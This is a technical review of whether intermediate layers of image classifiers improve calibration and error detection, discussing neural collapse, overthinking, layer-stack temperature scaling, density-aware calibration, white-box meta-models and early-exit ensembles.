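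$$I(C; x) \ge I(C; h_1) \ge \dots \ge I(C; h_L) \ge I(C; s)$$

In a ResNet, h_k has to be the output of a whole block, because the skip connection carries information around the layers inside the block.

### What a gain requires

Because s is a function of h_k, the information in a layer splits into two parts:

$$I(C; h_k) = I(C; s) + I(C; h_k \mid s)$$

The last term measures how much the layer could add. It is positive only if inputs with the same softmax output have different chances of being classified correctly, depending on their activations at that layer. The data-processing inequality allows such a gain but doesn't guarantee one.

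Suppose a classifier answers 200 photographs with a confidence of 0.90 each. For 100 of them the answer settles in an early layer, and 97 of those answers are right. For the other 100 it settles in a late layer, and 83 are right. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, since 180 of the 200 answers are right. But someone with time to check 100 photographs would find 17 of the 20 mistakes by checking those that settled late, and only about 10 by choosing at random.

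| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for every photograph | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 0.97 if settled early, 0.83 if late | 0 | 0.69 | 0.0851 | 0.295 |

The 0.030 fall in NLL is the conditional information that depth provides here. In this example, ECE does not measure the part of a proper score that Khalifa and colleagues, following earlier work, call "group loss". This loss is 0.07², or 0.0049, which is the difference between the two Brier scores.

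If both halves had been right 90% of the time, depth would have added nothing. This could happen even if late-settling answers were wrong much more often over the whole dataset, because their confidence might be correspondingly lower. Showing that depth adds information therefore requires comparing inputs with the same softmax output, not just finding a correlation between depth and errors.

### Training discards detail

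One possible reason for a gain is that a classifier has no use for most of what distinguishes one lion from another. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of convolutional networks on seven image datasets, continuing long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In the activations just before the logits they found four tendencies, which they named neural collapse:

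1. The activations of each class shrink towards their class mean, so the variation within classes goes to zero.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(K − 1), which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.
3. The final layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
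4. The network's answer becomes simply the class with the nearest mean.

In the limit, every training photograph of a lion would have the same activation before the logits, and so the same confidence. Only activations from an earlier layer could differ between a photograph where the lion fills the frame and one where it is hidden in long grass.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that when a ResNet18's activations collapse on CIFAR-10 training images, they don't collapse in the same way on test images. The last layers still compress the activations a good deal. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) put linear probes along VGG-19, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. By layer 7 the probes had reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, improved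 accuracy very little but reduced the number of directions in which the activations vary to roughly ten, the number of classes. They then trained probes to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never learned. These probes usually did best at the last layer before the tunnel and got worse inside it.

How much detail disappears depends heavily on the training data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, repeated the experiment with 64 networks and several unfamiliar datasets. They called a tunnel strong if probes at the last layer before the logits kept less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy, and found strong tunnels in 39 networks and almost no tunnel in four. Data augmentation raised the average share of accuracy kept from 64% to 78%, and more classes and higher-resolution images also increased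 it. Among widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. Much of the early work on difficulty used CIFAR, so it may exaggerate how much earlier layers add in larger-scale models.

### Evidence from transfer learning

Transfer learning, which reuses a trained network for a new task, directly tests whether the discarded detail is useful. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) applied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to 19 new tasks with 1,000 training images each. Their method, *Head2Toe*, trains a linear classifier on features selected from all layers. It averaged 65.8% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for a linear classifier on the last activation before the logits and 63.6% for retraining the whole network.

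The gain varied widely between tasks. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 84.1% on house numbers, but only from 87.4% to 87.6% on breeds of cat and dog, which resemble ImageNet's categories. In a simpler experiment, Evci and colleagues added the features of one earlier layer, choosing the best layer for each task. The gain had a rank correlation of −0.75 with how well the ImageNet features suited the new task, and the most similar tasks showed no improvement.

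Evci and colleagues also checked whether the extra features helped merely because there were more of them. They replaced the earlier layer with the last features of a second ResNet-50, trained from a different random seed. This did only 1% worse than the version with the earlier layer. The comparison is tilted towards the earlier layer, because they picked that layer by its accuracy on the test images and had no similar choice to make with the second network. Much of the gain might therefore come from having a second set of features, although using an earlier layer takes far less compute than adding a second network.

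Estimating confidence on ordinary test images is most like the tasks where Head2Toe gained nothing, which suggests that earlier layers should help more with unfamiliar inputs than with familiar ones. The analogy is loose, because Head2Toe predicts new labels, while a confidence estimate predicts whether the network's original prediction is right.

Even for unfamiliar inputs, features with less detail can work better. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse, meaning tighter clusters for each class, were better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images (a correlation of 0.77) and worse for learning new classes (−0.60). Tight clusters leave more empty space between the known classes, so an OOD image is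 more likely to fall outside them. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that compression helps by reducing false alarms. The raw image has the most information, but much of it concerns harmless variation, and a detector that reacts to this variation will flag normal images. They look for features that keep only what separates normal from OOD inputs.

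### Where in the network the detail is lost

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured information loss one layer at a time in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from a small patch of its input. They trained a linear decoder to reconstruct these patches from the layer's output and recorded R², the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovered.

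In seven of the nine networks, R² fell with depth, though not steadily, from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last, excluding layers that process only one position at a time. How much a layer compresses its input predicted the loss better than depth did. This compression was measured as the number of directions needed to capture 98% of the patches' variance, divided by the number of output channels. Layers with more output channels than directions lost almost nothing, however deep they were. In ResNet-50, the layers that expand the number of channels at the end of each block had an R² close to 1 throughout.

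Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones. If training made each layer discard irrelevant detail, the decoder should recover clearly less with the trained weights. It did recover less on average in 10 of 13 networks, but the difference was small, ranging from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the detail lost at a single layer is therefore lost because of the layer's shape. This doesn't refute neural collapse, because the random layer received the same input as the trained one, and earlier trained layers might already have removed the detail.

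A comparison of two datasets suggests that earlier layers had already discarded detail before the last layer. At the last layer of ResNet18, R² was 0.93 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 after training on CIFAR-100. Random weights produced nearly the same average difference between the datasets, so Spiridonov and colleagues attribute the difference to the layers' inputs. With only ten classes, the input to the last layer probably varies in so few directions that a decoder can easily reconstruct it. A high R² late in a network can therefore mean that the layer's input had little detail to lose. R² also weighs all variance equally, so it can't show whether the lost part was related to correctness.

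### Confidence can be too high

Another explanation is that the softmax itself is at fault. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and makes the network piecewise linear. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network becomes arbitrarily confident as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction.

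Multiply an input x by a growing number α. Beyond some point αx stays inside a single linear region, where the logits are

$$z(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

with a fixed matrix V and vector a. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to α. Unless V has identical rows, one logit pulls ahead of the others for almost every x, and its probability approaches 1. If two logits are 2α and α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Temperature scaling only delays this, because α can always outgrow a fixed T.

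The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They reduced overconfidence by also training the network to give low-confidence predictions on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a class that dominates the original classes far from the data.

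The theorem is a good reason not to trust the softmax on strange inputs, but it only weakly supports using early layers. The final layer multiplies the penultimate activation by fixed weights, so the gaps between the logits can grow without limit only if that activation does too. Measuring how far the penultimate activation is from those seen in training would therefore detect the problem without any earlier layer.

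Long training also inflates confidence on ordinary inputs, because higher confidence keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss. In a 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a late stage of training while test NLL got worse. But if training inflates all confidences in the same way, a single temperature can correct them. Inflation gives earlier layers something to add only if it differs between inputs with the same softmax output.

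### Later layers can overturn a correct answer

The final layers may also make an answer worse. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, say that a network overthinks an input when an earlier layer supports the correct answer. Overthinking wastes computation, and it is harmful if the later layers change the answer to a wrong one. To measure overthinking, they attached six small classifiers to a trained network, at points between 15% and 90% of its computation, and trained only these classifiers.

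On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, VGG-16's final classifier was right on 59% of the test images. At least one of its seven classifiers, six internal and one final, was right on 75%. So for 16% of the images, an internal classifier was right and the final one was wrong. Across the networks and datasets tested, an internal classifier was right on up to half of the images that the final classifier got wrong.

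That figure is an upper limit on what could be corrected, because the count requires only one correct answer out of seven. If an image could plausibly be either of two classes and the classifiers' answers vary between them, at least one answer will nearly always be right. Six classifiers trained on the last layer with different random seeds would also get some images right by luck, and Kaya and colleagues don't report that comparison. The result on 100 CIFAR-10 images, where a middle-layer probe was 98% accurate and the final answer 25%, has a similar weakness, because the images were selected using their true labels.

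Kaya and colleagues tested a practical rule that stops the network at the first classifier whose confidence passes a threshold. With the original weights frozen, the rule raised VGG-16's best accuracy from 58.6% to 60.4%, recovering less than two of the 16 points. Correct early answers that later layers overturned had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so they rarely triggered an exit.

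The early answers were much more useful against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker builds into a network during training. A white square in the corner made VGG-16 classify almost any CIFAR-10 image as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, but the backdoor made later layers overturn most of these correct answers, and the final classifier was right only 12% of the time. Stopping at the first confident answer raised the accuracy to 84%.

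Disagreement between layers can also serve as a warning without any change of answer. Kaya and colleagues add up the distances between the final probabilities F and those of the internal classifiers F_i, and call the result confusion:

$$\text{confusion}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \lVert F(x) - F_i(x) \rVert_1$$

On Tiny ImageNet, 5.5% of VGG-16's wrong answers had less confusion than the average correct answer, while 24% had more softmax confidence than the average correct answer. Confusion therefore missed fewer errors by this measure. The comparison is imperfect because the two averages may accept different shares of the correct answers, a problem AUROC would have avoided. It also doesn't show what confusion adds once the softmax is known. Still, among these explanations, confusion is the most direct evidence that earlier layers help to find errors on familiar images.

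### Averaging cancels errors

Earlier layers could help without containing anything special. If their errors differ partly from the final layer's, an average will cancel some of them. Suppose d predictors have errors with mean zero and variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of d variances and d(d − 1) covariances, divided by d²:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{d\sigma^2 + d(d-1)\rho\sigma^2}{d^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{d}\right)$$

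Averaging ten predictors reduces the variance by 72% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by only 18% if the correlation is 0.8. At 0.8, even adding more predictors could not reduce it by more than 20%. Layers of one network process the same image in sequence, so their errors are likely to be strongly correlated.

Early layers are also less accurate, which the formula ignores. Take two predictors whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, with σ₂ the larger. The weighted average with the lowest variance gives the worse predictor a positive weight only if

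$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

A layer whose errors are typically twice as large as the final layer's should get positive weight in a combination with the final layer only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. An unweighted average over all layers can easily be worse than the final layer alone.

Khalifa and colleagues' method, layer-stack temperature scaling, learns a nonnegative weight for each layer. In their networks, the last layer had the highest validation accuracy, yet several earlier layers received positive weights and the combination was better calibrated than temperature scaling. We would expect this if averaging explains the improvement, but discarded detail or overthinking could produce the same result.

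### Usable information

Mutual information counts everything a method with unlimited ability could extract, so it is a poor guide to what a real method can gain. Language models are an extreme case. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, almost surely gives different prompts different activations at the last token, assuming smooth activation functions and a random starting point for training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

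The last activation then identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines every earlier activation, so a reader with unlimited computing power could learn nothing more from the earlier layers. (This doesn't apply to softmax confidence, a single number that can easily be the same for two prompts.) Real readers have limited computing power, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovering the prompt as a problem with one correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues' own algorithm tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the activation matches, and it needs the activations at every position.

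A more useful quantity is V-information, which counts only what a chosen family V of predictors, such as linear probes, can extract:

$$I_V(h \to C) = \min_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log f(C)] \;-\; \min_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log f(C \mid h)]$$

The first term is the lowest NLL achievable without the activation, and the second is the lowest achievable with it. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase from one layer to the next, which is why linear probes usually become more accurate with depth. It can also decrease, so whether an answer is right may be easiest to predict from a middle layer, even when the last layer has lost no information.

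But a probe adds its own labels and parameters. Suppose a network is overconfident whenever it answers "leopard". A probe trained on labelled examples could learn this from the softmax output alone, so a researcher who gave the probe a middle layer's activations might wrongly credit that layer. Large probes can also fit chance patterns. When Spiridonov and colleagues shuffled the patches so that they no longer matched the outputs, the widest decoders still had an average R² of 0.12.

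When a method that uses all layers beats the softmax, the gain may come entirely from the logits or the activation just before them. Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, so 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 14, 12 and 11. ResNet-50's final layer has fewer outputs than inputs, so some changes to its input don't affect the logits.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

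| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Train the same probe with the same labels on the softmax, the logits, the activation before the logits and an earlier layer | Whether the gain needs an earlier layer or only a trained probe |
| Swap the earlier activations at random among inputs with nearly equal softmax outputs | Whether correctness depends on those activations once the softmax is known |
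| Replace the earlier layers with a second network trained from another seed | Whether averaging is enough to explain the gain |
| Vary augmentation, the number of classes and the length of training | Whether the gain grows with neural collapse |
| Apply temperature scaling before measuring the gain | Whether uniformly inflated confidence explains it |
| Compare overturned answers with those of several probes trained on the last layer | Whether overthinking exceeds what repeated guessing would produce |

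The most direct way to test whether early activations add information beyond the softmax is to swap them with those from another photograph. If a method does just as well after the swap, its advantage must come from the probe or the softmax. If the advantage disappears, the early activations contributed to it, and the other comparisons can help show why.

The second network is the most demanding control, because averaging separately trained networks is already a strong method. An earlier layer that only matches the second network would still be worth using, because the first network has already computed that layer's activations. But to support the claim that earlier layers contain something the final layers lose, the earlier layer would have to do better than the second network, or help on inputs where the second network doesn't.

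## Does giving every layer a vote improve an image classifier's calibration?

Layer-stack temperature scaling (LATES) puts a linear probe on every block of a trained network and combines the probes' logits with those of the final layer, using one weight per layer. Khalifa and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as an extension of temperature scaling. It is the most direct test of whether intermediate layers improve calibration. Other researchers have used several layers to predict whether an answer is right, to set a different temperature for each image, or to build an ensemble inside one network.

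### How LATES combines the layers

LATES doesn't change the network's own weights.

1. Train a linear probe on each block's activations to predict the true label. Each probe outputs one logit per class, as the final layer does.
2. Run held-out images through the network and stack the logits from all layers.
3. Find the non-negative weight for each layer that gives the lowest log-loss (another name for NLL) on those images.

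For a new image x, with z⁽ᵏ⁾(x) for the logits at layer k, the probabilities are

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{L} w_k\, z^{(k)}(x)\Bigr), \quad w_k \ge 0$$

If every weight except the final layer's is zero, this is ordinary temperature scaling with T = 1/w_L.

For example, if a two-class classifier gives two images the same final logits, (4, 0), those logits alone give each image a confidence of 0.98. LATES could have learned a weight of 0.6 for the final layer, 0.5 for one earlier probe and zero for the rest. If the probe's logits for the first image are (1, 0), the weighted sum is (2.9, 0) and the confidence is 0.95. If its logits for the second image are (0, 1), which are higher for the other class, the sum is (2.4, 0.5) and the confidence drops to 0.87. Temperature scaling uses only the final logits, so it would give both images the same confidence, which is 0.92 with a final-layer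 weight of 0.6.

LATES can also change the predicted class, which temperature scaling never does. With final logits of (1, 0) and probe logits of (0, 2), the same weights give (0.6, 1.0), so the prediction changes from the first class to the second. An improvement in ECE can therefore come partly from a change in accuracy.

The method adds only one number per layer to the calibration step, but the probes have many more parameters. If each probe on a ResNet-50 reads activations averaged over spatial positions, sixteen probes for 1,000 classes need about 15 million weights, all trained on labelled images. A comparison with temperature scaling therefore can't separate the effect of the extra layers from that of the extra training.

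### Why it should not do worse than temperature scaling

Since temperature scaling is a special case of LATES, the best LATES weights can't have a higher log-loss than the best temperature on the images used for fitting. They could have a higher log-loss on new images, because more weights allow more overfitting. Khalifa and colleagues prove a limit on this risk for two classes, a convex loss with a bounded slope, and a penalty on the squares of the weights.

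A standard bound from learning theory shows how such a guarantee works. Let ρ be the limit on the slope, n the number of held-out images and w* any fixed set of weights, such as the best temperature with zeros for all the other layers. With a suitable penalty, the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(\hat{w})] \le \text{loss}(w^*) + \rho\,\lVert w^* \rVert \sqrt{8/n}$$

The last term shrinks as n grows. For log-loss with two classes, ρ depends on the gaps between the logits at all the layers, so each added layer tends to increase it. If ρ is 10 and the final-layer weight is 0.6, the term is 0.24 with 5,000 images (10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the share Khalifa and colleagues used for fitting), which is more than most calibration methods could gain. With 128,000 images (10% of ImageNet's training set), it is 0.05. The theory therefore explains why LATES is unlikely to do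 much harm when held-out data are plentiful, but it doesn't predict an improvement.

The guarantee also applies only to the loss that LATES minimizes, and a lower log-loss can come with a higher ECE. Suppose half of a classifier's answers are right 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.65, its ECE is zero and its log-loss for predicting whether its answers are correct is 0.647. If it gives the first half 0.95 and the second half 0.40, the log-loss falls to 0.509 but the ECE rises to 0.025. The guarantee also doesn't cover images from a different distribution, such as blurred or noisy ones. A layer that was weighted appropriately for clean photographs may be the first to fail on blurred ones.

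### Results on five networks

Khalifa and colleagues tested LATES on five popular convolutional architectures, using both ordinary and corrupted test images. They report that it consistently improved on temperature scaling in accuracy, calibration and AUC for both kinds of image. The corruption tests matter because the proposition does not cover corrupted images.

On ImageNet, replacing temperature scaling with LATES lowered ECE from 0.060 to 0.023 and log-loss from 1.156 to 1.039. Better-calibrated confidence can explain only a small part of the fall in log-loss. If accuracy is 0.75 and confidence is 0.81, correcting the confidence lowers the log-loss of a forecast of whether the answer is correct by about 0.011, compared with the actual fall of 0.117. The rest probably comes from more accurate answers, confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones, or better probabilities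 for the classes the network didn't choose.

ECE ignores the probabilities of those other classes. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, prove that with three or more classes, a classifier's confidence can be perfectly calibrated while its log-loss is arbitrarily large. For example, predictions of (0.7, 0.29, 0.01) and (0.7, 0.2999, 0.0001) both have a confidence of 0.7, but if the third class is the true one 10% of the time, those cases add 0.46 to the average log-loss with the first prediction and 0.92 with the second. With 1,000 classes, the other 999 probabilities can differ in many ways that ECE doesn't measure.

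Khalifa and colleagues also combined LATES with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction several times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the ECE from 0.019 to 0.0045. An ECE this low is close to the limit of what the test set can measure. A perfectly calibrated classifier that made 85% of its 10,000 test predictions with a confidence near 0.99 and spread the rest evenly over ten lower bins would still have an ECE of about 0.005, because confidence and accuracy would differ by chance within the bins.

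In one of the dropout settings, LATES made accuracy and log-loss slightly worse. On CIFAR-100, an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between methods with the other variation in the results, found no significant gain in ECE. Measurement noise may be part of the reason. CIFAR-100 also has 10,000 test images, but networks make less confident predictions on it. These predictions spread over more bins, so even perfect calibration would give an ECE of roughly 0.01. Temperature scaling often gets close to that value already.

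### A weak baseline on ImageNet

The largest reported gain depends on a temperature-scaled ResNet-50 with an ECE of 0.060. That ECE is high compared with other ImageNet results, including one in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023), which averages over clean and corrupted images.

| Study | Network | Test images | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-152 | Clean | 0.019 |
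| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt | Clean | 0.016 |
| Tomani and colleagues | ResNet-152 | Clean and corrupted | 0.045 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Clean | 0.060 |

Tomani and colleagues' ResNet-152 had a lower ECE, even though the average included heavily corrupted images. LATES achieved an ECE of 0.023, about the same as temperature scaling alone achieved on clean images in the two other studies.

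These are different networks, so the table can't show that the baseline was wrong. The choice of held-out images may have contributed. Tomani and colleagues fitted their temperatures on 12,500 of ImageNet's validation images and tested on the remaining 37,500, while Khalifa and colleagues fitted theirs on part of the training split. If those images were easier for the network than the test images, the fitted temperature would be too low and the network would remain overconfident. The LATES weights came from the same images, though, so this wouldn't fully explain why LATES did better. LATES still improved a poorly calibrated network, but it is much less clear whether it would improve one with an ECE of 0.019.

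### A temperature for each image

Tomani and colleagues use the layers differently. Their method, density-aware calibration (DAC), measures how far an image is from the training data at several layers and raises the temperature when it is far away. At layer l, the distance s_l(x) is the one between the image's activation and its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The probabilities are then

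$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\bigl(z(x)/S(x)\bigr), \quad S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, s_l(x), \quad w_l \ge 0$$

DAC fits the weights on held-out images by minimizing the squared error of the probabilities. With final logits of (4, 0), a familiar image with S = 1.5 gets a confidence of 0.94, and an unusual one with S = 2.5 gets 0.83. Like temperature scaling, DAC never changes the predicted class, so it can improve only the probabilities. It ignores the neighbours' labels, unlike Deep k-Nearest Neighbors.

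Tomani and colleagues tested DAC on 18 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The table gives ECE, averaged over the clean images and the five severity levels, for four of their twelve combinations of dataset and network. ViT-B is a vision transformer.

| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
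| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.344 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.238 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.038 |

Most of the benefit was on corrupted images. On clean images, adding DAC to temperature scaling changed the ECE of six networks by between −0.004 and +0.005. Brier scores changed less than ECE. The ResNet-152's score fell from 0.636 to 0.633, and even VGG16's, where DAC nearly halved the ECE, fell only from 0.678 to 0.655. DAC can also worsen calibration. When Tomani and colleagues combined it with a calibrator that reshapes the logits while keeping their order, the ECE of the CIFAR-100 DenseNet rose from 0.110 to 0.150.

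Parameterized temperature scaling also sets a temperature for each image, using a small neural network that takes the final logits as input. On the ImageNet ResNet-152, its average ECE was 0.073, worse than with a single temperature, and adding DAC lowered this to 0.048. The distances therefore seem to provide information that this calibrator didn't get from the logits.

The learned weights indicate which layers that contribution comes from. DAC relied on a few layers, and the logits were never among them. But in the ResNets, one of the available layers was the output of the last block, which becomes the final layer's input after averaging over the grid. A high weight on that block's output therefore shows only that the logits leave something out, not that early layers are needed. Using every layer of a ResNet18 didn't make DAC reliably better than using a selection, and Tomani and colleagues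 suspect overfitting.

### Predicting whether the answer is right

Some earlier methods leave the class probabilities unchanged and produce a separate score for whether the answer is correct. In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) trained a second model, the meta-model, to predict whether an image classifier's answers are correct. The meta-model is "white-box" because it has access to the classifier's layers, while a black-box version receives only the final probabilities.

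Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a separate 10,000 images, they trained linear probes at 17 points in the network and meta-models that take all the probes' outputs as input. One meta-model was a logistic regression, and another was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees. In a second experiment, they gave wrong labels to 30% of the images used for training and tuning, which reduced the classifier's test accuracy from 90.4% to 77.4%. The test labels were correct in both experiments. The table shows the AUROC for separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

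| Score | Clean training labels | 30% wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Boosting on the final probabilities | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Boosting on all probes | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression on all probes | 0.88 | 0.87 |

With clean labels, the intermediate layers added nothing, and the logistic regression did worse than the softmax. With noisy labels, there was a large gain, from 0.74 to 0.88. Training a meta-model on the final probabilities accounts for 0.06 of that gain, and giving it the other layers accounts for the remaining 0.08. Comparing these two meta-models is better than comparing LATES with temperature scaling, because both meta-models learned from the same labels.

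Chen and colleagues also looked at which inputs the boosted model used. With clean labels, it relied mostly on the two highest scores from the last layer. With noisy labels, it barely used that layer and relied instead on layers 12 to 16, especially layer 16, the second-to-last. They suggest that the wrong labels had affected the last layer most directly. A probe on layer 16 alone might have achieved much of the gain, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

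These results concern ranking rather than calibration. Temperature scaling left the AUROC almost unchanged in both experiments, and Chen and colleagues didn't try to make their score a calibrated probability.

In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022) later tested the white-box method on other networks and found it worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors. Its AUROC was 0.902 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.921 for softmax confidence, and 0.803 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.868. So the method's benefit for error detection has appeared only when many training labels were wrong.

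Shen and colleagues' meta-model combines features from up to five layers and outputs a positive number α for each class. Dividing each α by their sum gives the class probabilities, and the sum measures the amount of evidence. With two classes, α values of (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.9, but the second pair indicates more certainty about that probability. When used to detect errors, the model's highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.922 on CIFAR-10 and 0.858 on CIFAR-100, which is no real improvement on softmax confidence. The comparison isn't exact, because the meta-model makes its own predictions and is scored on detecting its own errors.

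*Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* describes another score, ALICE, that people sometimes group with these methods because of the word "layerwise". Rajendran and LeVine (2019) define competence as the probability that a classifier's error is below a tolerance δ chosen by the user. The score is

$$\text{ALICE}(x) = P(\text{familiar} \mid x)\sum_j \mathbf{1}[\text{error}(x, j) < \delta]\;\hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

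Here error(x, j) is the error the classifier would make if j were the true class, and p̂ comes from a separate classifier trained on the activations of one layer. The familiarity term measures how close the activation is to those of the training images. If an error means a wrong answer, only the predicted class remains in the sum. An image with a familiarity of 0.9 and p̂ = 0.8 for its predicted class then scores 0.72. The score does not use the original network's softmax confidence.

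ALICE can use any layer, but Rajendran and LeVine ran all their experiments on the penultimate layer because it gave the best results, and they left combining layers to future work. On CIFAR-100, ALICE had a mean average precision (a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.978 for a well-trained VGG16, compared with 0.975 for softmax confidence. For an overfitted VGG16, the scores were 0.738 and 0.659. ALICE also continued to work for classes that had lost 95% of their training images, where softmax confidence failed. Its advantage was largest when something had gone wrong in training, as it was for the white-box model. These results support using the penultimate layer but provide little evidence about combining layers.

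### Ensembles of early exits

Kaya and colleagues used classifiers at several depths, called exits, to stop a network early. Averaging the predictions of all the exits instead turns one network into an ensemble. *High Frequency EEG Artifact Detection with Uncertainty via Early Exit Paradigm* (2021) used this idea to estimate uncertainty in recordings of brain activity. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), a review covering such medical signals, explains that disagreement between exits indicates uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, as it does in an ordinary ensemble.

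Ensembles of exits are usually trained differently from LATES. *SQUAD* (2026) describes the common method, which minimizes the final classifier's loss plus a weighted sum of the exits' losses. This joint training changes the whole network, so when such an ensemble is well calibrated, the cause may be the training rather than the use of several layers at test time.

The weighting also differs. *When Monte-Carlo Dropout Meets Multi-Exit* (2023), which combines exits with dropout, cites earlier evidence that an equally weighted ensemble of exits gives accurate uncertainty estimates. In the example with final logits of (4, 0), averaging the probabilities equally gives a confidence of 0.86 when the probe's logits are (1, 0) and 0.63 when they are (0, 1). LATES gave 0.95 and 0.87. Equal weights work well if the exits are similarly accurate, but they give a poor exit as much influence as a good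 one. *QUTE* (2024), which deals with very small devices, found that weak early exits led to poor ensembles. Adding layers to the early exits can help, but such devices have little memory to spare. LATES can avoid the problem by giving a poor layer zero weight.

*Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2023) corrects each exit with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the exit's fitted weights with a bell-shaped distribution around them, and then combines the exits in an ensemble. However, successive exits share most of their computation, so their uncertainty estimates are dependent, and *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (2023) argues that earlier work ignored this dependence.

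Kubaty and colleagues show that calibrating every exit perfectly, in the strictest sense, would make the ensemble pointless. If every exit gave the true probability of each class for each individual image, all the exits would give identical predictions, and the first would be enough. Combining exits only helps if they are wrong in different ways, which the averaging argument also requires.

Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition that even a constant confidence can satisfy, so calibrated exits can still differ. Kubaty and colleagues conclude that calibrating each exit separately doesn't ensure that later exits are better. In their analysis, later exits are better if each exit is calibrated on finer groups of images than the one before. LATES doesn't require calibrated probes, since it fits the weights to the combined prediction.

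### Stronger final-layer methods and transformers

Temperature scaling is no longer the strongest method that uses only the final layer. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibrators in nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data, ranking them mainly by improvement in Brier score. The best for problems with more than two classes was structured matrix scaling, from *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025). It multiplies the logits by a matrix, so one class's score can affect another's, and uses a penalty to prevent overfitting. In 20 image experiments, it beat a competing method about 95% of the time. The original matrix scaling, which lacks that penalty, was not much better than temperature scaling.

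New calibrators of this kind keep appearing. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026), for instance, passes every logit through the same small learned function. None of these methods requires probes or intermediate activations, so LATES would have to beat them to justify its extra computation.

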